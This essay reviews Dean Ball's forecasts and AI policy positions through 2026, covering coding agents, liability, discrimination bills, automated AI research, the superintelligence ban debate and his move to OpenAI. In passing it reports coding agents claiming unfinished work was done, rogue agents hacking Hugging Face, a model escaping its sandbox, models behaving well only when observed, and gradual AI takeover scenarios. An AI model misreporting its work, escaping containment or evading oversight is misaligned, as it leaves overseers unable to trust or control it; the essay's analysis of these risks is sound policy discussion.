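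By late 2026 mathematics had changed more visibly than the firm. Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, in September, though formal validation could take several years. By then it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, he wrote. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had not expected a result of that kind until about 2054. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have called this the time to panic. Ball's 25% forecast was about a smaller achievement in a shorter time, but he had correctly picked mathematics as a field where AI might make major advances.

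His reasoning also explains what AI mathematicians still do badly. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gave five systems ten problems and had thirty experts grade the answers. The best system solved nine, for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven for $36, but the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions and thought the exposition was generally weak. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, but judging whether it is readable and credits the right people is more like judging whether an email is tactful.

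None of this tests Ball's forecast for physical science, since a proof needs no laboratory. His forecast about firms is not yet confirmed either. Companies have bought a lot of AI. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. But Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Ball had said that adoption takes time, and that some established firms, protected by regulation, might never adopt AI.

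The employment figures fit his doubt about mass layoffs, but he was more worried about young people. He expected managers to stop hiring juniors except where the law required a human, the job involved the physical world, or the candidate was extraordinary. Millions of graduates might then find no use for what they had studied, and he saw a surplus of frustrated graduates as a source of political instability. National totals cannot settle whether he was right about hiring, because they can stay stable while hiring of 22-year-olds falls. Ball knew of very few good policies for the problem and proposed none.

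He also predicted that AI research would be among the first industries to automate, perhaps starting by the end of 2025. That looks right because, according to Stewart, OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was soaring by October 2026.

### Coding agents as "infant AGI"

While he worked at the White House, Ball could not run coding agents on his office computer. By January 2026 he was using them constantly, especially Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* lists what he had made with them in a month. The agents automated his invoices and his collection of every state AI bill, replicated three machine-learning papers, and built him a blog and dozens of educational games and simulations. They also built a program to trade options based on his own investment thesis and a model to predict American corn yields. He thought the corn model was very accurate, but it had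 not yet been tested against a harvest.

A coding agent can do so much because it works through the command line, where users control a computer by typing text. The language model runs in a data centre but can read and change files on the user's machine. It can also download data, rent more computers and use other AI models. Ball warned that the command line is dangerous because one short command can delete all of a user's files without confirmation.

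The agents were also careless with APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, and used them as if they always worked well. Unless Ball told them to read the documentation, they would exceed a service's limits and get blocked. They were overconfident too, and reported that work was finished when it wasn't. Ball made them write a plan before starting and, for an app, a full list of features with a way to verify each one. In effect, he was adding the easy checks that he had identified the year before as the condition for training.

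Ball called these agents "infant AGI". He thought they met some definitions of AGI and could help people far beyond programming, because so much work is done on a computer. Yet the world was mostly unchanged, which he explained by saying that AGI comes near the beginning of the story and people still have to discover what to do with it.

"Infant" is an important qualifier in that phrase. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. A worker with that record would need close supervision, which is what Ball provided. But the models were improving quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra estimates the same measure at about 12 hours for it, with a range of 5 to 66. Ball wrote in January that he would no longer be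 surprised to see AI's effects in the macroeconomic statistics by the end of 2026. By Todd's account in October, AI had not yet had a large effect on those statistics.

Ball also predicted that states would introduce hundreds of AI bills in 2026 and that almost none, "perhaps even literally zero", would be written with coding agents in mind. He expected them to be rules for chatbots instead. A bill about what a chatbot may tell a teenager would do little to regulate a program that can trade options or rent computers, but a law can cover agents without mentioning them. California's SB 53, which Ball had supported, applies to the developers of the largest models regardless of what people build with them.

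### Laboratories, liability and discrimination

Ball's policy advice in this period followed closely from his forecasts. He expected experiments to limit the pace of science, so he wanted the government to fund large automated laboratories, where machines test materials around the clock. He also wrote a great deal about American manufacturing, because inventions need factories. He considered China "miles ahead" in manufacturing. His advice is fairly safe, because the country would still have better laboratories if AI produced fewer ideas than he expects.

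Ball's argument about liability was more open to criticism. In the second part of *Where We Are Headed*, he asked readers to imagine a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, after which a few of them defame competitors. The company gave the instruction, a start-up built the agents and a frontier lab trained the model. An injured competitor would have every reason to sue the lab, which has the most money. Ball feared that a single judge and jury might then set a rule for the whole industry. He compared AI to railways, electricity and the internet, whose providers American law largely protects from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

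He proposed that labs could voluntarily seek certification from competing private bodies, overseen by government, in exchange for similar protection. Labs that stayed out would still face ordinary lawsuits. An obvious danger is that labs would shop for the most lenient certifier. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's preference for a market-driven system but sees limits to the proposal once AI becomes transformative or governments treat it as a national security matter. A certifier can price the harm from a defamatory sales agent much more easily than the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened.

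He reserved his anger for state bills on algorithmic discrimination. By February 2025, close to 20 bills resembled the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. As he read them, a developer could be liable for negligence if its model's output had unequal effects on different groups, even if nobody intended to discriminate. He thought labs would protect themselves by heavily censoring their models, just as those models were becoming useful for real research. He called this "an attack on the principles of open inquiry".

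The bills' supporters start from a problem that Ball passes over. Rejected job applicants seldom learn that software scored their applications, and an employer who bought the software may not know how it works. His preferred remedy, enforcing existing laws against discrimination, helps only people who can find out that they have a case. Duties to test the software, disclose its use and explain adverse decisions would produce evidence for enforcing those laws. American employment law also already looks at effects. Since 1971 it has let workers challenge a hiring test that disproportionately excludes one group, unless the employer can show that the test relates to the job.

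Real cases also support the concern. American hospitals used an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm ranked them below white patients who were no sicker. This bias could arise without anyone intending it, and it took an outside audit to find it.

The supporters have the better argument about software that decides who gets a job, a loan or medical care, but Ball has the better one about general-purpose models. Most of the bills concerned such decisions, so they usually wouldn't have covered a research report for a policy writer. But a lab sells the same model to the policy writer and the employer, and might train it with the employer's riskier use in mind. Ball's question about human baselines also deserves an answer, since a flawed algorithm may still be fairer than the manager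 it replaces. Texas moved towards his position in June 2025, when it enacted a law that forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate. Under that law, unequal effects alone do not prove intent.

Ball was by then drafting the AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. It proposed investment in automated laboratories and manufacturing, federal testing of frontier models for national-security risks, and a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs. It also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Ball has said he wrote it partly for officials who would later take AGI more seriously. This fits what he told 80,000 Hours after leaving government, that his big concern about regulation was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the future people fear. Federal testers and labour economists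 can start work before anyone agrees on when AGI will arrive, and later officials can use what they find.

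## Automated AI research and the dispute over superintelligence

Ball predicted in March 2025 that AI research would be among the first kinds of work to be automated. By early 2026 he thought this had started. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published on 5 February, he forecast that within a year or two each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. OpenAI, which had been the most open about its plans, expected to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" in about nine months and a fully automated research workforce in about two years.

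### Four premises and an imaginary lab

Ball argues that some form of automated AI research will arrive soon if four premises hold. First, AI research consists largely of tasks such as optimising complicated software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model. Second, much of that work is software engineering. Third, AI models are not yet geniuses but are reaching high levels of human competence. Fourth, lab leaders are serious when they call automation a near-term goal, and their staff are telling the truth when they say AI already writes much of their code.

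The premise about honesty requires trusting companies that benefit from sounding advanced. The premise about software engineering leaves out the hardest part of the job, as Ball partly admits. He wrote that models were unreliable at running experiments over several days, and that they "often fall down altogether" at coming up with interesting hypotheses. But he doubted that they needed to, since a brilliant researcher could give one good idea to an army of automated juniors, who would try out countless variations.

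Ball imagined a lab with 1,000 researchers and engineers, 800 of whom look for small gains within current methods, such as a better model architecture, cleaner data or faster training software. The other 200 explore new approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that human researchers improve a lab's algorithmic efficiency by about 400% a year, meaning that the same computing power yields a model four times better. If many more such gains remain, ten times as many researchers might raise the figure to 4,000%. Ball thought this unlikely, because the 800 may already be finding most of the practical gains. In that case, automation might raise the figure to 800%, or only to 480%.

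These percentages make the scenarios look further apart than they are, because efficiency gains compound. The scenarios are easier to compare by how often efficiency doubles. Ball doesn't do this calculation, so the last two columns below are not his.

| Scenario | Yearly gain | Multiplier | Doublings a year | Pace compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 400% | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
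| Automation adds a fifth | 480% | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Automation doubles the gain | 800% | 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Gain grows with the number of researchers | 4,000% | 40 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

At the current pace, a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes about three years and four months. In the 4,000% scenario it takes 15 months, which is less than three times as fast. If ten times as many researchers made discoveries ten times as quickly, efficiency would double 20 times a year and improve about a millionfold. So even Ball's "extreme" scenario assumes that most of the extra effort is wasted. There is good reason to assume this, because experiments need chips, and ten thousand automated researchers who share the computing power of one thousand cannot run ten times as many experiments. Ball saw that compute might remain the constraint and that managers would still have to argue over how to allocate it,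 though he also expected the labs to open far larger data centres within the year.

The table covers only the 800. Nobody can quantify what the other 200 might discover, and Ball's most dramatic scenario depends on them. He compared the two possibilities to a sports car speeding up from 200 to 300 miles an hour, which a bystander may barely notice, and a sports car starting to fly, which anyone would notice. A week later, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he wrote that in the bearish case, labs would release noticeably better models every month or two instead of every three or four months. In the bullish case, superintelligence would follow within a few months to a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. He thought something in between was most likely.

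### An early estimate of the speed-up

A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion, commented on Part II and estimated the overall speed-up from the AI of the day at under 50%, roughly the 800% scenario or below. The commenter expected the explosion only around the time AI could do all of the research, which was probably still some years away.

The comparison is rough because Ball's percentages describe how much computing power a lab saves, while the comment is about the speed of research and development as a whole. Neither directly measures how quickly models get better at tasks. Labs also improve models by buying more chips and collecting better data, and doubling efficiency may improve ability a lot on one kind of task and only a little on another.

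### Auditors for AI labs

Ball wrote in Part II that the public was relying on faith in the labs "for every aspect of AI automation going well". He opposed mandatory safety standards for the time being, because he doubted that officials could design good ones and thought that bad ones might make labs less safe. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act already made large developers publish their plans for catastrophic risk, including risks from models they use only internally. Ball thought this left a gap, because nobody checked whether labs followed those plans.

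He compared this to a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. In reality, private firms audit public companies against accounting rules that a private body writes and a federal regulator oversees. By Ball's rough estimate, audits cost companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Ball wanted similar bodies to verify that AI labs do what they promise in their safety and security plans, and to report their findings both publicly and privately. Federal agencies would oversee these bodies, which could also report to the government on what automated AI research means for jobs, competition and national security. No new law would be strictly necessary, since an insurer could make verification a condition of covering a lab.

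OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose early versions helped debug its training, on the day Part I appeared. Within 24 hours the Midas Project, an AI safety group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Ball would not comment on the merits because he was advising an organisation that was writing a report on the law. He argued that without a trusted referee, people would settle such questions "by arguing about them on the internet".

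Ball says his proposal could fail if verifiers grow too close to the industry, make it too expensive for new companies to enter, or let their checks become a formality. He doesn't mention that a lab with a weak plan can pass verification by following that plan faithfully, which is a more basic limit.

Ball had interests here too, and disclosed several of them. He was an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and held a small equity stake in an AI insurance start-up, which might gain if insurers began to require verification. His *Biography* also lists METR among the groups he advises. In Part II, he had named METR, an evaluator, as part of this growing field.

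Ball's tone had changed by 8 April 2026, when the Foundation for American Innovation posted *New Sages Unrivalled*. In it he wrote that the adolescence of AI and AI policy was over and that there was ultimately no plan for what came next. He took comfort in history, noting that the founders had little idea what the Constitution should contain a few weeks before they met to write it, and that "America has always winged it". Improvising is sensible when people can correct their mistakes, but those who fear superintelligence think that one mistake could be final.

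### Limits on what intelligence can do

Ball opposes a ban but accepts part of their case. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%", and that AI would be reliably better than the best humans in one to ten years, depending on the field. He also took bioweapons seriously, and responded sarcastically ("I look forward to suing them") to the argument that existing law is enough because a terrorist who causes a pandemic is liable for it.

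He disagrees with them about whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He explained why in *2023*, a Hyperdimensional essay from early 2026 named after the year he formed his views. He defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, which is different from knowledge. A baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would not invent all of modern science, because it would lack the observations. Some processes also can't be predicted by any shortcut, which the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. If a dry planet were about to gain an atmosphere, Ball thinks a superintelligence asked exactly where its rivers would run in 50 years would have to wait and see. Other knowledge is secret, or spread among so many people that nobody could write it down, as at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

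Taking over the world would require capital, dealings with unpredictable systems, hidden knowledge and a way past extensive human oversight, so Ball concludes that a hostile AI would fail even if nobody had built safeguards specifically against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants a global ban on AI development, has imagined a superintelligence that goes almost overnight from today's science to molecular machines that can conquer the planet. Ball says he would change his mind and support a ban too if he thought that was possible.

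The LessWrong post *What if superintelligence is just weak* replies that an AI only has to be better than people to beat them, not all-powerful. Such an AI could make a bioweapon without first deducing relativity from a falling apple, another feat Yudkowsky has attributed to superintelligence. The post asks readers to picture a world with a billion robots, where AI runs the armed forces, the laboratories and most companies. Ball himself describes a future version of Claude so embedded in American infrastructure that people can hardly imagine turning it off.

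A reader who commented on *2023* made the objection more precise. People run the world economy and build the machines that make advanced chips without predicting rivers 50 years ahead. An AI that could do the same work would fall far short of the powers Ball rules out, but it would no longer need people to keep it running. The commenter agreed that a takeover is unlikely if AI can't do all of that work, and asked Ball to name the tasks he thinks it will never do. Ball says in the essay he doubts AI will automate the whole economy, but he names no such tasks.

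Ball's argument works well against a sudden takeover, which matters because a slow one would leave time to notice and fix problems. It works much less well against an AI that spends years earning money, gaining trust and acquiring robots. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that capital is an odd obstacle to rely on, since companies build AI to make money. Ball's February essays also weaken the case for a slow transition, because he had included AI research among the fields that don't need slow physical experiments.

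Ball's other reason for optimism is that alignment, or getting a model to reliably follow a set of values, has gone fairly well. He thinks language models may be easier to align than people. He also expects the market to reward alignment, because nobody wants to delegate work to an agent with bad judgement. But customers can reward only the behaviour they see, so a model that behaves well only when observed would sell just as well. Ball concedes that nobody knows how well current methods will work on much smarter models.

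### The debate over a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The next month Ball debated the proposal with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute. The transcript is in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

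Ball's first objection was that no legislature could define superintelligence without also banning things people want. His example was an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences including AI research, and programs and reasons about law better than anyone alive. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers Tegmark feared, yet a ban might well cover it. He also argued that someone has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a group with official permission could do so, and it would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

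Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor can choose its own design, but it has to show that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. The law could similarly require an AI company to convince independent experts that its model won't help terrorists make bioweapons and that the company can keep it under control. Tegmark also cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, but wrongly said that it had more than a hundred thousand American victims. The US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug, and nearly all the victims were in other countries, which supports his position better than his own version does.

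Ball answered that aviation regulators never ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. They check the plane's parts against technical standards, and a system as general as a frontier model has no comparable list of parts to check. He also predicted that any industry threatened by AI would try to use the new regulator, until AI companies had to show that their models would not eliminate jobs. This plausible account of how agencies grow is a reason to limit the law to a short list of catastrophic harms, but Ball doubted that democratic politics would keep the law that narrow.

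Ball had a weaker answer when Tegmark asked whom a company would compensate if everyone were dead. He agreed that lawsuits are a poor remedy for rare disasters whose damage exceeds what a company could pay, and that such disasters are a classic case for public policy. He preferred measures further downstream for biological and cyber attacks, but offered none for extinction because he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen.

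Ball also suspected that no frontier lab would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. But models can also be dangerous before release. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that hundreds of rogue OpenAI agents hacked parts of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was still testing these agents, so a rule about what it may sell would not have stopped them.

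His worry about state power, however, soon had real examples behind it. In a June 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he criticised the Department of War for declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and other officials for imposing export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. He was more alarmed by a voluntary testing programme, run mainly by intelligence agencies, whose details would be classified. The government might then test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody may disclose. These are real abuses or risks of abuse, but they don't weigh only against Tegmark's position. The government did all this without a licensing law, so declining to pass one does not keep the state away from AI, and a good statute might limit what officials can do.

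All of these objections rest on uncertainty. Ball told 80,000 Hours that society is still far from understanding the shape of the problem. Since he fears that early rules will be hard to undo, he favours measures that would be useful in many possible futures. Screening DNA orders, measuring AI's effects on work and checking labs' safety claims all make sense whether superintelligence arrives in three years or thirty. None of them would stop a lab from building something it could not control, so people who fear that outcome find them inadequate.

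### At OpenAI

Ball announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to build a new team, Strategic Futures. He told Cognitive Revolution that frontier labs were becoming a new centre of political and economic power, and that he could not think clearly about them from outside. He compared the change to the birth of modern finance in the Dutch Republic and Britain. He also expected labs to make their most important decisions, about internal use of models and recursive self-improvement, before any public release, so laws triggered by release would not cover them. His team would look six to twelve months ahead and work closely with technical staff. OpenAI left lobbying to another group, and Ball kept the right to write independently.

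In the same interview he was open to a limited slowdown. He still expected recursive self-improvement to proceed without a sudden jump, but wanted to "measure twice and cut once". Antitrust law is one obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel. Ball was interested in a "no-action letter" from the Federal Trade Commission, which would publicly signal that it would not treat narrow coordination on a slowdown as a cartel. Such a letter would permit an agreement without forcing anyone to join. Ball, who was about to join Anthropic's main rival, also warned that companies could disguise anti-competitive moves as safety measures, and gave as an example Anthropic's safeguards that degraded the output of its model Fable.

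Within months his new employer, OpenAI, was considering the same question. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

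OpenAI has a large financial stake in this dispute. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, presented Ball's appointment as part of the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. A ban on superintelligence would threaten the value of those shares, whereas private verification would probably cost OpenAI little. A joint pause would also keep OpenAI from falling behind competitors while it dealt with its own problems, such as a shortage of computing power so severe in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Ball argued against a ban long before he joined OpenAI, so these interests don't explain his opposition. But they are a reason to examine more closely what he says about slowdowns from now on, especially about which companies they should bind.

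Since then, he has mostly written about the longer term. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched the team's blog in August by asking how free society should change so that individuals keep their rights and agency. In an October lecture at Harvard, he attacked what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus", the belief that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson. He also expected AI-related security incidents to get worse, and much of frontier AI governance to take shape "in a state of crisis". He turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which OpenAI published in November with a note that the views were his own.

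The lecture brings him closer to his critics, since the gradual handover he rejects is much like the world in the LessWrong post. He still thinks people can choose otherwise. His evidence is that someone told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would have expected far more unemployment than there is. But he acknowledges he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, he thinks society may have to give up "many foundational tenets of liberalism". Unemployment may be a poor early warning of that, because a company can keep all its staff while handing more and more of its decisions to software.
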